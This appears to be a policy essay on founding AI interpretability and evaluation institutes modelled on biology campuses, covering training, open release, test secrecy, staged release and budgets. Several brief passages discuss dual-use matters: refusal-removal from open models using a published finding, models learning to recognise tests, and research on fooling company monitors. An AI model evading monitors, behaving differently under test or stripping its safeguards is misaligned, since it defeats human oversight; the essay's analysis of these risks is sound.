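Few people enter AI safety by the route that biologists take, and many come through short programs in which an experienced researcher supervises them on one project. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which started in late 2021 and runs mainly in Berkeley and London. It lasts about ten weeks, pays its fellows and covers their computing costs, and lets the stronger ones apply to continue for six months or more. Recent rounds have had around a hundred fellows, and several hundred people have taken part in total. Its mentors come from AI companies, nonprofits and universities.

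MATS says that about four in five of its earlier alumni work on AI safety. That is a very good placement rate, but it needs the same caution as Janelia's 41%, because MATS selects people who already want to work in the field and many would have entered it anyway. Still, ten weeks can be enough to change what someone does next. Marius Hobbhahn, a former MATS scholar, founded Apollo Research, one of the four assessors now working at OpenAI.

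The companies run programs too. Anthropic's fellows spend several months on a project with the company's researchers, usually aiming at a public paper, and Anthropic has hired a large share of them. This arrangement is excellent for the fellows, but it means that some of the field's most promising newcomers get their first real training from a company whose models outsiders need to test, and then go to work there. Independent evaluators have to outbid the company or recruit from the people who are left.

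Other programs teach skills without a research project. ARENA, in London, gives several weeks of intensive practice in machine learning engineering.

### What a large institute could add

An institute's most obvious advantage over a short fellowship such as MATS is that it can train people for longer. In ten weeks, a fellow can test an idea that a mentor has already thought through, but can't build an evaluation suite, watch new models saturate it and learn why it failed. Someone who spent two years with a team like the one behind METR's time horizon measurements could. The institute could also keep the people it trained, whereas MATS relies on other organizations to hire them.

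A doctoral program is a less obvious choice because it would train few people and AI changes quickly during the years a PhD takes. If about 5% of its scientific staff were PhD students, as at Janelia in 2019, a 200-person institute would have about 11 and graduate two a year, while MATS takes around a hundred people in a single round. A student who started in early 2021, when the leading language model was GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, would only now be finishing if they took Hopkins' average of 5.9 years.

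Johns Hopkins School of Medicine's *Admissions Information for the PhD in Neuroscience* lists a stipend of $52,000 a year, less than a third of what Ai2 has advertised for a postdoc. To attract good students, an institute would probably have to pay them much more than the university does, and the university might object.

A few PhD places would still be useful for interpretability. Working out how a trained model represents what it knows can take years, and a student can do it with open models and publish everything. Evaluation is a worse fit because universities expect a thesis to be public, and a student who had spent three years testing unreleased models under a company's confidentiality terms might have very little to put in it. She would be better off doing that work as a staff member.

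The more promising plan is probably a paid residency of one or two years, open to people with or without a doctorate, alongside a small degree partnership like the Hopkins one. Joint professorships like Arc's would help attract senior researchers who don't want to give up tenure, but they also make it easier for those researchers to leave, as they did at Ai2.

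## Open release and its limits for hazardous findings

The biology campuses give away dyes, fly strains, microscope designs, data and AI models, sometimes long before publishing a paper about them. An AI institute could share most of its software the same way, but it would have to be more careful with test questions and with findings that could help someone cause serious harm. Biologists have begun to face harmful findings too, so their institutes also offer examples of restraint.

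### What the biology campuses give away

Many of Janelia's products are physical objects that have to be shipped. By 2019, according to Rubin and O'Shea, it had provided more than 5,600 samples of its fluorescent dyes, about six for each laboratory that received any. Companies also sell versions of the dyes. A fruit fly collection in Bloomington, Indiana, distributes Janelia's fly strains, and Addgene had sent out DNA for use with them more than 2,700 times. Microscopes are harder to share because few biologists can build one from plans. Janelia supplied plans to those who could and had granted more than 270 research or open-source hardware licenses. Four of its microscopes were on the market or being prepared for sale.

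The Allen Institute mostly releases files, which cost almost nothing to copy. It began putting mouse atlas data online two years before *Nature* published the atlas paper. Because it does not wait for papers, outsiders can publish a discovery from the data before the people who collected it do. Few university scientists would take that risk, and *Why It Takes a Village to Manage and Share Data* notes that individual scientists have many disincentives to share. The Allen Institute's staff have fewer, because their job is to produce data for others. Most of its early researchers also came from genomics, where Human Genome Project scientists had agreed in the 1996 Bermuda Principles to share their data rapidly with everyone.

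Janelia's openness allowed FlyWire to use its images to map a whole fly brain first. A university professor would probably call that being scooped, but it was a good result for a charity that wanted the map to exist.

Arc released Evo 2 along with its training data and code, much as Ai2 does with Olmo. By the time *Nature* published the paper 13 months later, people had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from GitHub and the training data more than 48,000 times, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026). Download counts include people who never use what they download, but some groups have clearly built on the model. One made a compact version for studying how DNA folds, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. Arc also uses AI agents to find public single-cell data and process it uniformly for its Virtual Cell Atlas.

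Openness suited all three institutes because their donors wanted wide use and did not need income from the products. A tool also tends to become more valuable as more people adopt it, because users can compare results more easily and find its faults. This reasoning holds only if no funder wants an advantage over other users and extra users do no harm.

### A year's head start

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, created Biohub, which joined Arc's partnership to collect drug data. In April 2026 Biohub committed $500 million to the Virtual Biology Initiative, a five-year effort to collect data for AI models of the cell, and promised to make the data it generated "open and freely available" (Biohub, 2026). The Allen Institute and Arc planned to take part.

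By October the total was $1.8 billion. CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push* reported that Meta, Google DeepMind and the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs were investing a combined $300 million, and that the U.S. Department of Energy would add more than $500 million over five years. The total also includes more than $500 million that the government had already spent on existing datasets, so over a quarter of it is not new money.

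Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, said that commercial funders get "embargo periods" in which they can work on the data before the public can. Infobae reported that the embargo lasts one year and gives the companies exclusive use of the data. Government-funded data carry no such restriction. Biohub's announcement, *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026), calls the result "an open resource for the research community" and does not mention the embargo.

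The one-year embargo is a reasonable trade if the companies would not otherwise have paid. Everyone eventually gets $300 million worth of data, which a drug company would normally keep for good. But Biohub hopes for accurate models of the cell within five years, and the embargo takes up one of them. Rives expects the first dataset in about a year. If the companies have paid for it, other scientists may not see it until late 2028, and by then the companies could have announced models that nobody else has the data to check. The embargoed share may also grow, because Biohub plans to approach pharmaceutical companies next.

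The same terms would ruin an evaluation institute. A company that saw the test questions a year early could train its models on them.

### What Arc left out of Evo

Laboratories have to request Janelia's dyes, so the supplier knows who has them. Arc has no such record of what people do with copies of Evo 2 and cannot recall them, so its scientists had to decide before training the model what was safe to release. They left viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of the training data and kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria.

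Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) gave "potential ethics and safety risks" as the reason for excluding viruses that infect humans from the model's training data. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and members of her lab advised the team on responsible release. "We just wanted to be extra careful," Brian Hie, one of the project's leaders, told The New York Times (2026). Arc found in tests that the exclusion made the model perform poorly on human viruses, as intended, though later work suggests the protection is only partial.

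The decision drew more attention when Hie's team used Evo models to design working bacteriophages. The team chose to imitate a virus that infects only *E. coli* and that scientists have studied for close to a century. It posted the results in September 2025, and *Science* published them in August 2026. Peer review may well have improved the paper, but it could not control the spread of the method, which had already been public for almost a year.

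The Irish Examiner's *Safety fears as scientists make first viruses designed by AI* reported that the team urged others who design whole genomes to consult safety and security professionals throughout. *Science* ran a commentary by Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reported that they called the work promising but argued that nobody should use AI to generate genomes for viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. They also recommended keeping sensitive viral sequences out of training data, which Arc had already done.

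Hanke told The New York Times that Arc's precaution was "quite commendable" because the scientists "don't get any guidance from anywhere". Hanke also pointed out that scientists have no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus that has never existed. The National Institutes of Health had introduced a policy against experiments that would make biological agents more harmful a week before the paper appeared. The agency said the policy does not prohibit computer-based research unless it involves "an entity of concern".

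### Whether leaving data out is enough

Arc's exclusion was voluntary, and the next developer may not make the same choice. In Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that researches safeguards for biotechnology, said, "Currently we're running on a lot of goodwill." *AI and biosecurity* (2024) made the same objection before Evo 2 existed. Two of its authors had signed a voluntary pledge by developers of biological AI, but the paper called such pledges insufficient, because society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to keep live Ebola virus safe.

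Developers have set different limits on access to their models. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the public website for Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. Google can tighten that rule at any time, but Arc cannot restrict files that people have already downloaded. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses and rates its risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* did include human pathogens, but it argues that its models are much less risky than Evo because they analyze sequences and do not write new ones. That distinction is sensible, but in both cases the developers were judging their own work.

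Caution also hinders scientists who study viruses to stop them. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* lists biosafety among the reasons AI has been slow to help virologists. Engineers writing in Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* want research on designed phages to continue because phages may treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

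Allison Berke of RAND wrote in Scientific American that nobody knows how training data translate into abilities, so a model might be able to infer things about dangerous viruses from more general data. If so, leaving out data on those viruses would not be enough, and developers could not tell in advance how much more to leave out.

Some researchers therefore want controls on the data itself. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 had endorsed a plan to treat certain biological data like sensitive health records. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and his colleagues recommend tiers of access, similar to the safety levels used to determine which laboratories may handle which germs. This would bind every developer, including those less careful than Arc, but it would not affect data already public.

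DNA synthesis provides a later checkpoint, because a designed virus is harmless until somebody makes its DNA. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily screen what customers request. In 2025 Microsoft found that some toxic proteins designed by AI could get past this screening, and it helped produce software fixes. Exclusion and screening together are safer than either alone, since a supplier can still catch a developer's mistake. Software has no equivalent checkpoint, because someone who learns how to disable an AI model's safeguards can do it immediately on the same computer.

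### Test questions

An evaluation institute would mainly produce tests, and publishing a test can spoil it. AI companies train language models on huge amounts of internet text, so if a test is online with its answers, a high score may show only that the test was in the model's training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, wrote about a thousand new arithmetic problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the best ones did about equally well on both.

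METR keeps most of its time-horizon tasks private for this reason. But a test kept from the public may still be available to an AI company. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by the research organization Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this, and in January 2025 Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems or solutions, and Epoch kept some problems back as a check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but it still got to see the test first, much as Biohub's commercial funders will with their data.

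Tests of dangerous knowledge pose a further difficulty because a good question may itself teach something dangerous. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (2024), a public test, contains more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. Its developers removed questions they considered too sensitive. Like Arc's scientists, they could release their work to everyone because they had left out the most dangerous material. This omission also makes the test a less direct measurement, since a high score shows that a model knows the surrounding science but not that it could help someone build a weapon.

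### Results and interpretability findings

Evaluators sometimes withhold results as well as test questions. In May 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of five models from major companies and identified them only by color. Readers learned that several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but not which ones. This is enough to warn governments of the problem, but it doesn't help customers choose a model and puts little pressure on companies to improve.

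Interpretability is harder to divide into safe and unsafe parts, because the same finding can help both the people who oversee a model and the people who want to evade its safeguards. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026), for example, describes using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to screen genetic material from mixed samples, such as soil or sewage, for features that matter to biosecurity. Arc's open release of Evo 2 made this defensive use easier. The researchers kept their own code and data private because of the risk of misuse, but they offer access on request after a review of who is asking.

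Also in 2024, researchers reported that in many open chat models, a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused a harmful request. Developers can use this finding to see how shallow their safety training is. People soon used it to remove the refusals from open models and posted the altered versions online. Publishing it was probably still right, since people could already remove those refusals in other ways, but an institute could not assume that would be true of its next finding.

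Publishing AI research also carries a risk that publishing genetics research does not, because AI companies train new models on published papers. If a paper explains how a monitor catches a deceptive model, it may end up in the training data of the models that the monitor is supposed to catch. Something similar has happened by accident. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes hallucinated details from fictional scenarios in the company's research on AI deception. Anthropic had published transcripts from that research, and they had ended up in the model's training data. The mistake was fairly harmless, and Anthropic caught it.

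### Staged release

An institute can also release something to a few people first and to everyone later. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Benjamin Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) discuss the period between when a developer discovers a worrying ability and when the public gets it. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic first gave it to about 50 partners, who it says found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and then to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. Many of the flaws stayed secret so that defenders could fix them before attackers learned of them.

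OpenAI has since given selected developers and government partners early use of its life-science models for work on biodefense. A White House order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary channel for companies to let the government test a model for up to 30 days before release. The channel covers cybersecurity, and the testing is partly secret. Trump et al. think 30 days is a poor guide for biology, where assessing a risk may take months. They would end a delay when a specified task is complete, such as an audit or an update to the software that screens DNA orders.

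Their most useful point is that delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the time to fix something. An interpretability institute that found a way for models to fool a company's monitors could tell the company, wait for a repair, and then publish. If it found a general way to strip the safeguards from open models, waiting might not help, because nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded. In that case, the institute would have to choose between publishing the finding and withholding it permanently.

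A delay can also serve the developer's interests. Trump and colleagues warn that it can become "a moat, a liability shield", or a way to take important decisions out of public view. They want developers to publish what triggered the delay, how the testing worked and what changed as a result. They also want outsiders such as public health agencies and foreign institutions to have access, because a developer that gives access only to its business partners will hear from people with reasons to agree with it.

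Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Competitors exposed the flaw in Arc's 2025 contest by exploiting it, which they could do because Arc had published its scoring rules. A private test may contain wrong answers or broken tasks that the institute's staff have missed. Outsiders cannot repeat a result if they can't see how it was obtained, and Anthropic's redactions left readers of METR's November study of the company in that position.

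For its 2026 contest, Arc published the scoring method and kept the final answers private. An AI evaluator could do the same, and could publish each set of harmless questions once models had mastered it, because keeping the set secret would then serve little purpose. It could never safely publish the hazardous questions, but it could let a second group of experts inspect them and the raw results in confidence, and promise beforehand to publish the group's conclusions even if they disagreed with its own. Reviewers would be hard to find, because few people know enough about both AI and biological weapons, and some of them work for the companies whose models the institute would be testing.

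## Which features would carry over to an AI interpretability or evaluation institute

Janelia took almost 20 years to map a fly's nervous system, and flies did not change in that time. AI companies own the most capable models and replace them every few months. Computing can cost an AI institute more than salaries, staff could earn several times as much at the companies they study, and AI agents now do some of the work that the biology campuses hired people for. These differences determine how much of the campuses' design a founder could reuse.

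### Tests that wear out

The Allen Institute's 2006 mouse atlas has stayed useful because mice of the same strain still have almost the same brains. Tests of AI models go out of date much faster. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best models could solve only a few. About 14 months later, Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning the best models solve nearly all the problems and the test can no longer tell them apart. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR described its time-horizon tests as "close to saturation" and expected a second version to be running on models within 6 to 18 months.

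An institute needs enough teams to replace each test before it stops being useful. If a test takes 18 months to build and stays useful for 14 months, a single team building one test after another would leave the institute without a working test for four months out of every 18. Two teams on overlapping schedules would close the gap. If each test took three years, as the Allen Institute's atlas did, the institute would need three teams.

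Some measurements don't saturate in this way. METR has begun to measure propensities (what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do) and monitorability (how easily people can tell what it is doing). A count of how often a model lies, for example, remains useful as models become more capable. But a model may learn to recognize a test and behave better during it, which would make these measurements less useful too.

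This is much less of a problem for interpretability. Anyone will be able to download an identical copy of the same Olmo checkpoint in ten years, whereas a supplier can't guarantee identical mice. The risk is that a finding about an old, small model will not hold for a new, large one. Biologists take a similar risk when they study flies to learn about people, but AI models change much faster than the human brain.

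Ownership of the models also matters more for evaluation than for interpretability. An evaluator can't test an open model in place of an unreleased one. An interpretability institute can often study open models instead, but it then misses the models that people worry about most. Peter Clark, Ai2's interim chief executive, said in an interview that Ai2 published in May 2026 that too much of the industry's work on how models behave "is happening behind closed doors".

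### What chips and people cost in 2026

Most AI researchers rent chips by the hour, and prices rose in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of an NVIDIA H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives November 28 prices of $2.95 for the H100 and $10.85 for the much newer B300. The cloud provider Nebius lists the same two chips at $4.50 and $9.50 on demand in its *AI Cloud pricing*, with discounts for customers who reserve large clusters for several months.

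These figures measure different things, and EconoTimes does not name its indexes, but they are close enough to budget with. It is harder to predict whether rents will rise or fall, since they can rise even as chips age. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that rents had risen 35% since January for the H100 and 160% for its successor, the H200. Those figures came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus in recent weeks.

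GPU availability can be as much of a problem as price. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s early in the year, half the providers it asked had sold out.

Pay has risen too. METR offered between $158,000 and $276,000 in an older, undated advertisement, and between $286,000 and $503,000 in one from 2026. Both ends of the range are about 80% higher, though the jobs may not be identical.

The AI companies pay far more than that. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That is three times the top of METR's range, before any salary. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that at the end of June Anthropic had $23.7 billion of expense still to record on shares it had awarded to staff. That is about $4.5 million for each of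 the 5,300 people it employed in September, to be recorded over roughly two years. This is an accounting figure, and some staff will get far more than others, but it gives an idea of what people may give up by leaving early.

A nonprofit does have some advantages in hiring. METR says it can probably sponsor foreign recruits for H-1B work visas that are exempt from the annual cap, whereas companies normally have to enter a lottery. Anthropic's stock-market listing may also help, because some of its employees will soon be rich enough to live comfortably on a nonprofit salary. Eligible employees could transfer up to 10% of their covered shares from the first day of trading, and can transfer a further 35% after the company's annual results. An evaluation institute would have to require them to sell their remaining shares before joining.

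### Agents that do part of the research

Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These numbers come from a document meant to sell shares, and more code does not mean proportionally more research, but they still weaken Rubin's case for employing long-term engineers to make prototypes reliable. If agents can do much of that engineering, a project team of 12 might need fewer people or build more tools.

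Interpretability has used AI labor for longer than most fields. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a small older model, responded to, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. People could not have done this by hand in a reasonable time. But only about 1,000 explanations scored highly, and researchers still had to work out whether the problem was the explanations, the scoring or the idea of explaining single neurons.

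Agents probably reduce the number of people who write code and run experiments more than the number who decide what to test and whether to believe the results. This fits with METR's disappointment in the evaluations that models designed and with its 2026 job advertisement for people who can "spot bugs in transcripts" of a model's work.

Agents also cost money. SemiAnalysis paid an average of about $5 per million tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure usage). At that rate, a researcher whose agents used a billion tokens a week would spend $260,000 a year, as much as renting ten H100s around the clock. An evaluator has another problem, because the best agents belong to the companies it tests. It can't put one company's secrets into a rival's model, so for confidential work it may have to run weaker open models on its own chips.

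### The features in turn

| Feature | Interpretability institute | Evaluation institute |
|---|---|---|
| Internal funding | Fits | Fits, and matters more |
| Small labs | Fit | Fit only for inventing new tests |
| Project teams | Fit once a method works | Fit, as the main structure |
| Shared facilities | Fit | Fit, with separate secure areas |
| Fixed terms for people | Fit for lab heads | Don't fit, though assignments should rotate |
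| Fixed terms for research areas | Fit if much shorter than 15 years | Fit for single tests, not for subjects |
| Geographic separation | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

**Internal funding** suits interpretability because its gains, like those of HHMI's investigators, take longer to appear than most grants last. It suits evaluation because government grants are slow, and by the time one arrives, the company may have replaced the model that the evaluator applied for money to test. Clark argues that a nonprofit can spend time on problems that need "sustained attention", but it can do so only while its donors agree, as Ai2's staff have learned. A new institute should not copy Janelia's ban on government grants. Janelia can afford the ban because of HHMI's endowment, but a charity that depends on a few AI fortunes can't.

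**Small labs** have already done well in interpretability. The 2024 discovery of the pattern that controls refusals in chat models, for example, began as a MATS project and required only open models. A lab of three with good AI agents can now write software that would once have needed a project team. Independent small labs suit an evaluator less well, because it promises to test particular models by particular dates, and lab heads who choose their own questions might all choose to work on something else. If each lab had its own procedure, an apparent difference between two models could come from differences in how the labs tested them. An evaluator would still benefit from a few small groups that invent new tests or new ways of fooling a company's monitors.

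**Project teams** are the feature that evaluation needs most. METR's advertisement says its evaluations do not yet run with the "scale, reliability, and speed" that regulators would need to write them into rules. An evaluator could borrow the Allen Institute's idea of control slides by including in every batch an old model with a known score and a dummy agent that does nothing. If the old model's score changed or the dummy passed a task, the staff would throw out the run.

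Interpretability also involves production work. Researchers who want to sort a model's activity into readable patterns have to train a new auxiliary network for each model, and often for each layer. In 2024 Google DeepMind did this for its open Gemma 2 models and released more than 400 of these networks for free. Few university labs could have afforded to make them. In March 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving this approach lower priority, partly because a much simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests. The networks are still useful to other researchers, but the episode is a warning against building a large team around a method before small labs have found out what it is good for.

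**Shared facilities** carry over almost unchanged, with a computing cluster in place of the microscopes. A cluster that every group uses stays busy, so the institute can sign a long contract. At the rates above, that cuts the price by about a third, from $4.50 an hour on demand to $2.95. The cluster also needs engineers who make it easy to load a large model and change its internal values, as the National Deep Inference Fabric does for universities. An evaluator would have to keep each company's material on a separate part of the cluster.

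**Fixed terms for staff** would do less harm than they did at Janelia, because people who leave an AI institute can usually find a better-paid job within weeks. The main difficulty will be keeping them until their terms end. Seven years would be a sensible term for the head of an interpretability lab, given how late the benefits appeared in the HHMI study. Rotation would suit evaluators better than fixed terms, since they are harder to replace and leave knowing several companies' secrets. American law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to hand over after five years, to prevent the partner from becoming too close to the client. An institute could similarly keep its evaluators for decades while moving them from one company to another.

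**Fixed terms for research areas** carry over, but Janelia's 15 years is far too long for AI interpretability, where DeepMind's team changed direction within a year of its major release. A review every three to five years, with closure as the default, would fit better. An evaluation institute can't close a subject like biological weapons on a fixed date, because the danger may remain. But it can set an expiry rule for each test, such as retiring it once the best model passes 90% of the tasks, so that staff don't keep refining a test that is no longer informative.

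**Geographic separation** kept Janelia away from university culture, but an AI institute needs independence from AI companies, which a remote location won't provide. METR expects its technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, close to the companies where some of them work as embedded evaluators. Its rules on money do more for its independence than a remote campus would. Ai2 was far from Silicon Valley and still lost much of the Olmo team to Microsoft. An evaluator needs a locked building, but that building can be in a city.

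### A budget of $150 million a year

Suppose a donor gives a new institute $150 million a year, slightly more than Janelia's operating budget. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- Administration, the building and security take $25 million, which leaves $125 million for research.
- A staff scientist earns $395,000, the middle of METR's 2026 range, and a lab head earns $503,000, the top of it.
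- A postdoc earns $160,000, roughly what Ai2 has advertised, and a PhD student gets the $52,000 that Johns Hopkins pays.
- Benefits and payroll taxes add 25% to every salary.
- Each researcher has eight H100s running all year at $2.95 an hour, which costs $207,000.

The 25%, the $25 million and the eight chips are guesses. The rest comes from published prices.

If the institute followed Janelia's staffing pattern, using Rubin and O'Shea's 2019 figures, about 12 of every 100 researchers would lead labs, 27 would be postdocs, 5 would be PhD students and 56 would be staff scientists. Researchers would cost an average of $409,000 each, or $616,000 with their chips, so the institute could afford 203 of them. That would give it about 24 labs, with about 70 staff scientists left for project teams and shared facilities. Janelia itself supports more than 350 scientists on $130 million.

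The Allen Institute has almost no trainees, so a budget based on its model counts everyone as a staff scientist. Each would cost $494,000, or $700,000 with chips, and the AI institute could afford 178. If the "handful" of projects at the Allen Institute for Brain Science in 2016 means five, each had about 60 people, and 178 researchers would be enough for three projects of that size.

The choice of pattern therefore changes the number of researchers by only 25, much less than other assumptions in the table do. Most of that gap comes from low-cost postdocs, who might not accept $160,000 when companies offer so much more. The choice affects the work much more, because one institute would pursue 24 lab heads' questions and the other would make three large products.

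| Assumption changed | Researchers, Janelia's pattern | Researchers, Allen Institute's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 178 |
| All staff scientists earn $503,000 | 181 | 150 |
| H100s cost $4.50 an hour | 173 | 154 |
| One H100 per researcher | 287 | 241 |
| 32 H100s per researcher | 101 | 95 |
| Eight B300s per researcher, at $10.85 an hour | 107 | 100 |
| Everyone gets another $1.5 million a year, like OpenAI's average stock award | 59 | 57 |

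Matching OpenAI's stock awards has the largest effect on the number of researchers, but no sensible donor would try it. Among realistic choices, the number and type of chips per researcher matters most. Going from one H100 per researcher to 32 cuts the Janelia-style institute from 287 researchers to 101. Computing starts to cost more than people at about 16 H100s per researcher, or between four and five B300s.

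The number of chips an institute needs depends on its work. One H100 is enough to study a small open model, but it takes more than ten just to hold Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in memory. An evaluator that tests models over the internet needs few chips of its own but pays for tokens, unless the models' developers waive the charge, as they do for METR. A founder should therefore decide which models the institute will study before deciding how many people to hire, since hiring first could leave 200 researchers waiting for chips. Janelia settled on its culture before choosing its research subjects, but a fly lab and a mouse lab cost roughly similar amounts, whereas the cost of an AI lab depends on the size of the models it studies.

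### One campus or several organizations

The same money could instead fund three separate organizations, each larger than METR, which would have advantages for evaluation. If a company fell out with one evaluator, the other two would still be testing it, whereas a company that fell out with a single national evaluator could shut out all independent testing. Separate evaluators can also check each other's results and disagree in public. If one loses its donor, or a company hires its whole leadership, as happened at Ai2, the others carry on. Each could take different companies, so they would not need internal walls between the people who know Anthropic's secrets and the people who know OpenAI's. OpenAI divided its November 2026 assessments among four organizations.

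Having three organizations would provide enough protection to justify employing 18 fewer researchers. Each organization would need its own finance department, security team and landlord. If each spent $12 million on such overheads, the total would rise from $25 million to $36 million, and the number of researchers in the Janelia-style model would fall from 203 to 185.

A single large institute could refuse weak testing terms more easily than three smaller ones, because companies would have nobody else to turn to. If companies can choose who tests them, they can pick the evaluator least likely to embarrass them, and three evaluators competing for access may each ask for a little less. People who can lead this work are also scarce, so three directors may be harder to find than one, and small buyers struggle to rent chips in a shortage.

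The last advantage of size is having tool-builders beside the people who need the tools, which Janelia's founders cared about most. An interpretability lab that found a new way to detect deception could try it with the evaluators down the corridor the same week. This argument for size is strong for interpretability, where most of the work uses open models and can be shared with colleagues, but weaker for evaluation, because confidentiality would prevent many of those conversations even inside one building.

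So the case for a campus is good for interpretability but doubtful for evaluation. A donor with $150 million a year would probably do better to build one interpretability institute with a large shared cluster and support two or three independent evaluators, which could use the cluster for work that isn't secret. The evaluators would need to agree on the minimum access they will accept, or the companies could favor whichever one accepted the least.
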